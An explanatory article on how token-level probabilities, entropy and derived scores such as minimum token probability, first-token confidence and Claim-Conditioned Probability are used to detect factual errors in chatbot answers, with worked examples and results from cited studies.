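# Token-level confidence as a sign of factual errors in chatbot answers, and its use for correction during generation

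## How a chatbot assigns a probability to each token

Token-level confidence is the probability that a chatbot's language model gave to each token, or small piece of text, when writing it. Researchers use these probabilities to find statements that may be false. A low probability on a name, date or number is a warning sign, and some systems respond to it before the answer is finished, for example by searching for a document or rewriting the sentence. But chatbots state some errors with high probability, and many low probabilities have nothing to do with facts.

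*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given some text, the model returns a probability for every possible next word. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all" and "the" are likely, while "of" and "wasn't" are not. To write a passage, the software picks one word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A chatbot answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability too.

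### Tokens

The model's unit is the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often built by byte-pair encoding. The version on the University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a collection of documents, makes the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. These pieces can be as small as single characters or bytes, according to the course notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*.

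One fact therefore often spans several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of a paper by Einstein. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how to show uncertainty to users, gives the example of "uncertainty" split into "un", "certain" and "ty". Each piece has its own probability. After "un" and "certain", few pieces other than "ty" are likely, so a long word or surname can have one low probability and several high ones.

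### From logits to a chosen token

At each position the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. The probability ratio between two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.7 times as probable.

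In an invented example, a chatbot is writing about an obscure composer and has reached the words "She was born in the year". For simplicity, there are only four candidates for what comes next, and each is a single token. Real vocabularies are far larger and may split a year into two tokens.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
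| 1871 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.84 |
| 1874 | 1.0 | 0.22 | −1.51 | 0.11 |
| 1878 | 0.5 | 0.13 | −2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1881 | −0.5 | 0.05 | −3.01 | 0.01 |

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here 1871. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive text, so chatbots usually use sampling, which draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. With plain sampling, this chatbot would write 1871 in about six answers out of ten and 1881 in one out of twenty. Only one year can be right, so at least 40% of its answers would give the wrong year.

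Plain sampling sometimes produces odd sentences because, although each very unlikely token is rare, there are so many of them that together they turn up fairly often. The usual remedy is to divide every logit by a number τ, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Values below 1 shift probability towards the most likely tokens, values near 0 amount to greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. At τ = 0.5, the probability of 1871 rises from 0.60 to 0.84. This change adds no information about the composer, so a threshold chosen at one temperature does not carry over to another.

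### Log-probability and entropy

The probability of the nth token, or token probability, is P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁), the probability the model assigned to the token it wrote, given all the text before it. That text includes the user's question and the chatbot's own words so far. Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this number, called the log-probability, which is zero when the probability is 1 and negative when it is lower. Raising e to the log-probability recovers the probability, so a log-probability of −0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 0.60. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of many tokens can be combined by adding their logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities.

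Token probability concerns only the token that decoding picked. Entropy describes the whole distribution at one position:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and for four candidates it reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all four are equally likely. The four birth years above give 1.53 bits. If the model had given 0.97 to 1871 and 0.01 to each of the others, the entropy would be 0.24 bits. Token probability and entropy can give conflicting signals. If sampling drew 1881 from that second distribution, the token probability would be 0.01, a strong warning of a possible error, while the entropy would still be 0.24 bits, which would suggest confidence.

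Some papers calculate entropy with natural logarithms instead of base 2. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the Bank of Canada in which "raise" has probability 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.90. The same distribution has an entropy of 1.30 in bits, so entropy figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base.

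### Probability of the text and probability of the truth

A token probability is the probability that a particular piece of text comes next, not the probability that the statement is true. Suppose the composer's biography had read "She was born in" instead of "She was born in the year". The sentence could then continue with a town. If the model gave half of the probability to place names, the probability of 1871 would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, even though the model's information about the year was the same.

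*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that several equally acceptable phrasings raise entropy just as several competing answers do. Certainty also varies with the kind of token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a study of models' reasoning, sorted tokens by the characters in them and found that punctuation and formatting, mathematical symbols, and digits all had higher average certainty than word-like text, in every model and on every metric. Two answers can therefore differ in average certainty merely because one contains more digits.

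A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write that token, which can differ greatly from the probability of the event it describes. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model on ten prompts about chance events. Told to flip a coin, both models answered "heads" in all ten trials, with an average token probability of at least 0.998, although a real coin gives heads half the time. Told to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered "4", with a probability above 0.9, when the true figure is one in six. Adding the word "fair" to the prompt barely helped.

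Training gives a reason to expect a link between these probabilities and truth. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer adjusts the network to give a higher log-probability to the word that comes next in an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) observes that none of this text is labeled true or false. But if thousands of documents give the same birth year for a person, the probability concentrates on that year. If the year appears in only one obscure document, or in none, the network has no pattern to go on, and the probability tends to spread over many plausible candidates.

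*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind OpenAI's article, describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. The paper also gives a rule of thumb for models straight after pretraining. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Errors of this kind should be detectable in the token probabilities, but a falsehood repeated in many documents may not be, because probability can concentrate on it as easily as on a truth.

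Chatbots also go through post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin list three stages: instruction tuning on example requests and responses, preference alignment on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last two make the model more likely to give responses that people or automatic checks approve of, which can move token probabilities away from the frequencies in the original training text.

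### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several kinds of failure. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Only 35% of the papers defined it as a confident or plausible error. Early work on text generation used it for output unfaithful to a source, such as a summary containing a detail missing from the original article. As chatbots spread, many authors extended it to errors about the world.

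The kind of error that matters for token-level confidence is a wrong or invented statement presented as fact, such as a wrong birth year for a real composer or a symphony that nobody ever wrote. This excludes "I am not sure, but perhaps 1871", even if 1871 is wrong. Kim and colleagues argue for the same exclusion, because a hedge alerts readers to a possible error, while a flat assertion gives them no reason to check. The exclusion depends only on wording. A chatbot can write "She was born in 1871" without a hedge even when the token probability was 0.30, and an error warning is useful because it alerts the reader to that hidden number.

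Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucinations, which are errors about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which include departures from a supplied document, ignored instructions and self-contradictions. An answer can contain one kind without the other. If a user asks for a summary of a concert programme that misprints 1871 as 1817, a summary that repeats 1817 is faithful to the programme but factually wrong, while one that gives 1871 is correct but unfaithful. A detector's good results on summaries are therefore weak evidence that it will work on questions the model answers from its training alone.

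### Calibration and the quality of a detector

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. For example, 80% of the dates to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17.

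Calibration is a property of the probabilities, but an error detector also needs a threshold. It flags every claim (a checkable statement in an answer) whose score crosses that threshold. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that are flagged. If 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the detector flags 150, of which 60 are wrong, its precision is 40% (60 of 150) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). A stricter threshold, which flags fewer claims, usually raises precision and lowers recall.

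AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct claim, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a badly calibrated model can still have a high one. Unlike precision, it does not depend on how common errors are, so a developer cannot judge from AUROC alone whether users will find the warnings worth reading. The detector above raises a false alarm on 90 of 900 correct claims, or 10%. If a better chatbot got only 20 of 1,000 claims wrong, and the detector's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, it would flag 12 errors and 98 correct claims. Precision would drop from 40% to 11% with no change in AUROC.

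### Access and timing

The signals a detector can use depend on its access to the model. With the full model, typically one whose developer has released the weights (the trained numbers inside the network), a researcher can read every logit, inspect the network's internal activations and change how decoding picks tokens. With probabilities only, the researcher sees the text plus log-probabilities for the chosen tokens and perhaps a short list of alternatives. Toney-Wails and Wails received the top 20 candidates at each position and had to group all the others together, which makes the computed entropy slightly too low. With text only, a researcher has to estimate uncertainty indirectly, by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers, or by running the finished text through a different model with open weights. Pesaranghader and Li warn that the second method measures the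 other model's uncertainty, which may differ from the original chatbot's.

Names for these levels vary. Kang and colleagues call them white-box, gray-box and black-box access. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) distinguishes only white-box and black-box access, and the documentation of the software package *UQLM* (2025) uses "white-box" for methods that need only token probabilities. Readers therefore have to check whether a "white-box" method needs the model's internals or just its log-probabilities.

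Detection methods also differ in when they run. A method that runs after the answer is finished can use every token, generate further answers for comparison and take time to check each claim, but the user may already have read the error. A method that runs during writing has only the text so far. Token probabilities suit detection during writing because the model already computes them as it picks each token, and no second answer is needed. Early detection is especially useful because the model writes from left to right and conditions each new token on the text before it. Once the wrong year, "1871", is in the text, the model may give the composer's age at her first concert, her schooling and the date of her death to match it.

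## Scoring a name, a date or an answer from its token probabilities

A useful warning applies to a whole name, date or answer, so a detector has to combine the probabilities of several tokens into one score. The choice of formula matters because a wrong name often contains only one low-probability token, usually the first, and the high-probability tokens after it can hide it in the combined score.

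### Minimum, average and normalized product

For a phrase of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, compared three scores:

minimum = min(p₁, …, pₙ)

average = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n

normalized product = (p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Without the root, the product is the probability that the model writes exactly this phrase. It shrinks with each added token, so long names look more doubtful than short ones. Taking the nth root corrects for length. The normalized product equals e raised to the average log-probability. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the normalized product, so a high perplexity means low confidence.

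Suppose a chatbot names the obscure composer's teacher. The table scores three invented surnames it might give.

| Surname | Token probabilities | Minimum | Average | Normalized product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dravenko | 0.35, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Ilmarsen | 0.78, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| A ten-token double surname | 0.35, then 0.98 nine times | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The model gave "Dra" a probability of only 0.35, so most of the probability went to other beginnings. Once "Dra" was in the text, "ven" and "ko" were almost certain. Dravenko therefore has the same average as Ilmarsen, whose tokens are all fairly likely. A threshold of 0.5 on the minimum flags Dravenko, while the same threshold on the average or the normalized product flags neither name. The problem gets worse with longer names. The double surname has an equally doubtful start, but its average is 0.92.

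Varshney and colleagues preferred the minimum token probability for this reason. In their example, a model that is uncertain who the US president is gives "Joe" a low probability but "Biden" a high one, because "Biden" so often follows "Joe".

The minimum has its own weakness because it ignores every token except the least likely one. A phrase with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 gets the same score as one with 0.5, 1 and 1, although the model had a one-in-eight chance of writing the first and a one-in-two chance of writing the second.

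Developers can also use the margin between the two most probable candidates, or the mean or maximum entropy over the phrase. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, computed all of these for short answers and code from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 models, then trained classifiers to combine them. Combining scores from a single answer had limited benefit, while combining scores that compare several sampled answers worked nearly as well as combining all the scores. The single-answer scores probably carry much of the same information, since they all summarize the same few probabilities.

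### How strong the signal was in GPT-3.5

Varshney and colleagues tested their scores on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family. They asked it for an article on each of 150 topics in sport, music, politics and other fields. To avoid obscure subjects, they drew the topics from long Wikipedia articles. They checked the first five sentences of each generated article by hand against web search results. In the few cases where they found nothing to support or contradict a sentence, they counted it as wrong.

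They also judged each key phrase, or concept, separately. They asked the model to list the important phrases in its own sentence. For a sentence about a physician's birth and education, it listed "London", "1820", "medicine" and "University of London". An off-the-shelf tool for finding names missed many important phrases, and a keyword tool picked up unimportant words such as "born" and "eventually".

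The error rate fell as the minimum token probability rose, both for concepts and for whole sentences. On average, wrong concepts had a probability about 0.15 lower than right ones. The minimum separated wrong concepts from right ones better than the average or the normalized product of the token probabilities.

For whole sentences, the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Scoring a sentence by the lowest probability among all its tokens gave an area of 0.568. Using only the tokens of key concepts raised the area to 0.623. The improvement makes sense because key concepts made up only about six of a sentence's roughly 19 words. The rest includes phrases like "best known for", where a low probability may only mean that other wordings were possible.

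Both areas are weak. Flagging sentences at random gives an area equal to the share that are wrong, here about 0.475, whereas random guessing always gives the same AUROC. The better score, 0.623, is only 28% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score, and nearly four in ten warnings were false. Varshney and colleagues therefore used low probability only to choose which concepts to check against a web search.

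### Short answers and long answers

The minimum token probability works much better on short answers than on long ones. *Lowest Span Confidence* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared single-answer scores on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. On four question-answering datasets, the minimum had a mean AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the normalized product.

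On some datasets the normalized product did worse than guessing. With Llama-2 7B on CoQA, a set of conversations about a supplied text, its AUROC was 0.32, so wrong answers tended to have higher scores than right ones. The marking may be partly responsible, because Qiao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it closely resembled a short reference answer. A full sentence containing the right fact could fail that test, while its predictable filler words raised its normalized product.

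The minimum token probability lost its advantage on long responses. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and descriptions written from supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. FELM contains open-ended responses with human judgments of each segment.

| Score | Four short-answer datasets | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Normalized product | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
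| Lowest word pair | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The minimum token probability fails on long text because a longer answer is more likely to contain a token with a low probability for a harmless reason, such as a rare but correct name or an unusual split of a word into tokens. Suppose that 1% of tokens in correct answers have a probability below 0.05. A correct answer of five tokens then has about a 5% chance of containing at least one such token, while one of 200 tokens has about an 87% chance. Averages also fail on long text, because one wrong phrase barely changes the mean of 200 tokens.

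Qiao and colleagues proposed a compromise, the lowest word pair (see table). Their method averages the token probabilities within each word, averages each word with its neighbor, and takes the lowest pair average in the response as the score. A single odd word has less effect, while two doubtful words in a row still lower the score. This depends on using the arithmetic mean for the pairs. If one word scores 0.001 and its neighbor 0.99, their arithmetic mean is 0.50, but their geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 0.03, so one odd word can again dominate. On RAGTruth, using geometric means for the pairs cut the AUROC from 0.59 to below 0.39.

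One RAGTruth response contained the unsupported claim that France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War. The method ranked this response among the most suspicious 0.1% because of the word pair "opposed Indian", although the response's perplexity was unremarkable. But the method missed invented instructions for baking eggs in an oven, which the model had written with high probability throughout.

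Smoothing can also hide a low-probability token in a short answer. If the tokens of a one-word surname have probabilities of 0.35, 0.99 and 0.98, the word's average is already 0.77 before the method includes the neighboring word. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, the plain minimum beat the lowest word pair for two of the four models.

An AUROC of 0.6 on long text is close to guessing. The FELM test was also harder because the models supplying the probabilities had not written the responses. Even so, a single score for a whole long answer seems a poor warning of errors. Scoring each name, date or claim separately keeps the number of tokens per score small and shows the reader which parts to check.

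### Why the first wrong token matters most

Most of the signal in a wrong phrase is in its first token. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth's annotations of unsupported phrases and recomputed the logits of four models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had written between about 1,400 and 1,950 such phrases, with a median length of six to eight tokens. For each position in a phrase, they measured how well several scores separated its tokens from tokens outside unsupported phrases. Entropy and perplexity each separated first tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in every model. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5 with every score.

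The probabilities of the tokens after an error are weak evidence of it, because the model conditions those tokens on the error. Suppose the chatbot writes that the composer studied in Vienna under the court organist, when she actually studied in Prague. Just before "Vienna", the probability may be spread over several cities. After "Vienna", the next words only have to suit someone who studied there, so "under the court organist" may be quite likely.

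An AUROC of 0.8 may overstate how well the first token reveals errors. The first token of a correct phrase is also a choice among many candidates, but Snel and Oh compared the first tokens of wrong phrases with all sorts of other tokens, including easy word endings. They checked that the pattern did not appear at the same distance from the start of error-free responses, but this check did not single out the first tokens of correct phrases. The result also varied widely between responses.

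Short answers allow a fairer comparison, since right and wrong answers both have a first token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Entropy was highest at the first answer token and dropped sharply afterwards. First-token entropy separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average entropy over the whole answer, while entropy at the second and third tokens did much worse.

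Sok and colleagues then gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. When the correct answer had at least two tokens, this fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. For Llama-3.1 8B, the first token alone fixed more errors than all the longer prefixes combined. Many errors therefore depend on how the answer begins, which is also where they are easiest to detect.

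But the correct first token is also a hint. A model given "P" as the first letter of the host city of the 1900 Olympics could guess Paris without having learned the fact. To test this, the researchers paired each correct start with a wrong start of the same answer type and about the same probability under the model. Four models continued the correct start with lower entropy than the wrong one on 60% to 67% of questions, where chance is 50%. This suggests that the models had some information about the right answer even when they failed to produce it.

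Using that information without knowing the answer is harder. The researchers had Llama-3.1 8B answer each question 36 times, starting once with each letter and digit. At least one attempt was correct for 64% of questions, but choosing the attempt with the highest total log-probability raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 52.2%. An uncertain first token can show where an answer may have gone wrong, but token probabilities alone rarely identify the correct answer.

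### First-token confidence

If the first token carries most of the signal, a detector for short answers could ignore the rest. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this with a score they call first-token confidence. Their software skips punctuation and labels such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It then takes the 100 most probable candidates at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

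φ = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the rescaled probabilities and K is 100. The result is 1 if one candidate has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

φ is useful for ranking answers, but it is not a probability of being right, and it can be high even when the model has a large chance of giving a wrong answer. The maximum entropy for 100 candidates is 6.64 bits, so an even split between two answers, which has an entropy of 1 bit, gives a φ of 0.85. The four birth years in the earlier example have an entropy of 1.53 bits and give a φ of 0.77, although the model had at least a 40% chance of writing a wrong year.

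Gabriel and Wang tested it on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from PopQA, another set of short factual questions. They prompted three open models (Llama-3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) to answer in as few words as possible, and used a larger Qwen model to judge the answers.

The main competing method measured agreement among repeated answers. For each question, the researchers sampled ten more answers and used an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, to group answers with the same meaning. The score was the share of samples that matched the original answer. This method is related to semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, but is simpler.

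| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten samples | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording among ten samples | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Model's stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. Its lead over agreement in meaning among sampled answers was statistically significant in only three of the six, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two methods as matching. First-token confidence takes less computation because it needs only one answer, while the sampling method needs eleven plus the entailment model. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised AUROC by 0.021 on average.

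Gabriel and Wang did not test the probability of the whole answer, and their table omits the minimum and average across tokens, so it does not show whether the first token is better than the older single-answer formulas. They tried only K = 100, and they warn that a Qwen judge may favor Qwen's answers. They also limit their conclusions to short English answers given without retrieved documents, from open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Services that reveal only the top 20 candidates, as in Toney-Wails and Wails's experiments, would require a smaller K.

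Sok and colleagues later measured first-token entropy in 16 open models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and two other sets of short questions. AUROC ranged from 0.633 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, to 0.832 for Llama-3.1 70B, but it did not always rise with size. Qwen2.5 scored 0.801 with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.752 with 72 billion.

Gabriel and Wang do not expect the score to catch wrong answers that a model gives with high probability. The score can also be misleading when a correct answer has several spellings, because the probability is divided among them. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give the example of Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and another beginning of the correct answer together had about half of the probability, but each was less likely than "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, which had 0.31.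 The low first-token score is a useful warning here, but the same division among spellings can lower the score of a correct answer.

### Finding the doubtful token in a sentence

Chatbots often answer in sentences, where the first token may be "The" or "She" and contains no fact. Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 9B to answer in a complete sentence, collected 500 responses, and located where the answer itself began in each. On average, entropy peaked there in both right and wrong responses, but the two groups overlapped substantially. In individual responses, the token with the highest entropy was the start of the answer only 20% of the time, and within one token of it 32% of the time. The probability of the chosen token was no better a guide, as its AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.62 around the start of the answer, with no peak.

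A detector that only looks for the most uncertain token will therefore often flag the wrong part of the sentence. It first has to find the names and dates, for example by asking the model to list them, as Varshney and colleagues did.

Even in a short answer, the first mistake may come after the first token, as when a model should answer "Adam Smith" but writes "Adam Levine", an example from Yeom and colleagues. In 37% of the Llama-3.1 70B answers they counted as wrong, the first token could have started the correct answer, and the model had given such tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2. That share is probably too high, because they counted an answer as wrong unless it contained an accepted answer word for word. By this standard, the model got 45% of questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions right, whereas Sok and colleagues, who used another model as the judge, measured 91%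 on TriviaQA and 54% on Natural Questions. In Sok and colleagues' data, the first token was right in only 7.4% of errors, averaged over 16 models.

First-token confidence can miss errors of the "Adam Levine" kind, because "Adam" may be both likely and correct. Entropy at the second token can still signal the error. In the largest models that Yeom and colleagues tested, it was about 0.05 when the answer continued toward a correct name and substantially higher when it didn't. The minimum token probability over the whole name includes the second token, so it could catch some errors that first-token confidence misses.

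## Telling doubt about facts from doubt about wording

Entropy alone is a poor guide to errors, as Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kernel Token Contradiction* with two cases. Suppose a chatbot describing a product has just written "$1," and splits its probability for the next token evenly between "699" and "499". The entropy is 1 bit, and at least one of the two prices is wrong. A few words later, the model splits its probability evenly between "an" and "the". The entropy is again 1 bit, but either word would do. A score that uses only the probabilities is the same in both cases, so any threshold that flags the price also flags the article. Telling them apart requires some information about what the candidate tokens mean.

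### Three kinds of uncertainty

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a model's token probabilities:

- Uncertainty about which claim to make next. A biography can mention the year of a person's graduation before her field of study or after it, and both orders are accurate.
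- Uncertainty about wording. The model may divide its probability between "art" and "painting" for the same field of study.
- Uncertainty about the fact. The model may divide its probability among "painting", "acting" and "sculpture" when the person studied only one of them.

Only uncertainty about the fact is a sign of a possible error, and the other kinds cause false alarms.

### Claim-Conditioned Probability

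Fadeeva and colleagues designed Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), a score meant to measure only uncertainty about the facts. An OpenAI model first splits a finished answer into claims and finds the words in it that express each one. This matching failed for about 5% of the claims from one chatbot.

For each word in a claim, the software takes the ten most probable candidates at that position and extends any word fragments to whole words. It then puts each candidate in place of the original word, after the claim's earlier words. An entailment model compares each new version with the original and gives it one of three labels:

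- Entailment means that the candidate expresses the same fact in other words.
- Contradiction means that the candidate gives a different fact of the same kind.
- Neutral means that the candidate would have started a different kind of claim.

The score for the word is a ratio that leaves out the neutral candidates:

CCP(word) = P(entailment) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction))

Here P(entailment) is the total probability of the candidates labeled as entailment, including the chosen word, and P(contradiction) is the total probability of those labeled as contradiction.

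In an invented example, the chatbot writes that the obscure composer "graduated in 1892".

| Candidate | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 (chosen) | 0.5 | entailment |
| 1894 | 0.2 | contradiction |
| Vienna | 0.2 | neutral |

The score is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or 0.71, if we ignore the remaining 0.1, which many unlikely words share. The plain token probability is only 0.5, because it counts "Vienna" as an alternative to 1892. If the third candidate had been another way of writing 1892, its probability would have been added to that of 1892, and the score would have been 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78.

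In the example of the composer's birth year, 1871 has a CCP of 0.60 after either "She was born in the year" or "She was born in", even though place names are also plausible after the second phrase and halve the token probability of 1871. CCP stays the same only if the entailment model labels the place names neutral and the other years contradictory. Fadeeva and colleagues show a real case in which the candidates were several years and "Norway", and the entailment model correctly labeled "Norway" neutral.

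The software calculates a claim's uncertainty by multiplying the scores of its words and subtracting the product from 1. Function words such as "the" and "in" always get a score of 1, so they have no effect. If "graduated" has a score of 0.9 and "1892" has a score of 0.71, the product is 0.64 and the claim's uncertainty is 0.36. The software flags the claim if its uncertainty is above a threshold chosen using other data.

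If no candidate gets the label "contradiction", the ratio is 1, however improbable the chosen word was. Suppose the chatbot gives a probability of 0.4 to "She studied in Vienna" and 0.4 to "She studied in Prague". A person can study in both cities, so an entailment model could reasonably label the pair neutral. The ratio would then be 1 and would not reflect the chatbot's doubt about the city.

### Results with models from 2023 and 2024

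Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people, written by seven models in four languages. The English biographies covered 100 of the most famous people since 1900, and FActScore, an automatic fact-checker, compared 12,723 claims with Wikipedia. The table shows the AUROC of CCP and two simpler scores. The last two columns give CCP's area under the precision-recall curve and the share of claims that FActScore did not find supported. That share is the area that random flagging would produce.

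| Model | CCP | Product of token probabilities | Highest token entropy | CCP's precision-recall area | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 28.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 21.8% |
| Jais 13B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 15.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 10.6% |

CCP had the highest AUROC for every model, but its warnings were still weak. With Vicuna, its precision-recall area was barely better than that of random flagging. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the hardest case, perhaps partly because OpenAI's service returned only five candidates per position. AUROC also fell for every method as later sentences were included. The researchers suggest that models begin a biography with well-known facts and move on to less certain ones.

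Some of the apparent mistakes came from FActScore, which agreed with human annotators on only 77% of 100 hand-checked Vicuna claims. CCP, which uses no outside documents, had an AUROC of 0.78 against the human labels, compared with 0.72 for FActScore, which has access to Wikipedia. But only about 30 of the 100 claims were unsupported, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the other languages, where people checked all the claims, CCP had an AUROC of 0.64 for a Chinese model, 0.66 for Jais in Arabic and 0.68 for a Russian model. For GPT-4 in Arabic it was only 0.56. Fadeeva and colleagues attribute the low score to the small number of errors, since 92.5% of GPT-4's claims were correct.

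They also tested variations of the design on Vicuna's biographies. Multiplying the word scores worked slightly better than taking their minimum or average. The amount of context given to the entailment model mattered more. AUROC was 0.66 when the context was only the earlier words of the claim, but fell to 0.59 when it was everything before the word in the sentence, because the model focused on the text that both versions shared and labeled too many candidates as entailment. Using five candidates instead of ten lowered AUROC by 0.02, and using more than eight brought no further gain.

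### Weighting by relevance and merging synonyms

Other methods remove only part of the unwanted uncertainty. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) presents a method, SAR, that gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. SAR deletes one token at a time from the answer and uses a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. The deleted token's relevance is 1 minus that similarity. SAR then rescales the relevance values to add up to 1 and uses them as weights in an average of the tokens' negative log-probabilities.

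In an example from Duan and colleagues, a model answers a question about the ratio of mass to volume with "density of an object". Most of the uncertainty comes from "of", which hardly affects the meaning. Suppose the four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. Their geometric mean is 0.63. If the tokens are weighted by how much they affect the meaning, with 0.7 for "density", 0.2 for "object" and 0.05 for each of the other two, the mean rises to 0.84.

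This weighting alone made little difference. Across four chatbots from 2023 and two question sets, the mean AUROC was 0.678 with weighting, 0.675 for the plain sum of negative log-probabilities and 0.644 for their unweighted average. Giving more credit to sampled answers that resemble one another helped more, with a mean of 0.727 for this step alone and 0.724 for both steps together. SAR's token weights can't separate doubt about wording from doubt about a fact when both occur at the same important token. If the model splits its probability between "TV" and "television", the chosen word gets a low probability and a high weight.

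*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) addresses that case without an entailment model. Before the chatbot answers, the software sorts its vocabulary into groups of tokens with similar meanings, using the model's numerical representations of them. At each position in the answer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the chosen token's group. It also adds the probability of any token that matches the beginning of the text from that position on, so "tele" and "televis" both count towards "television".

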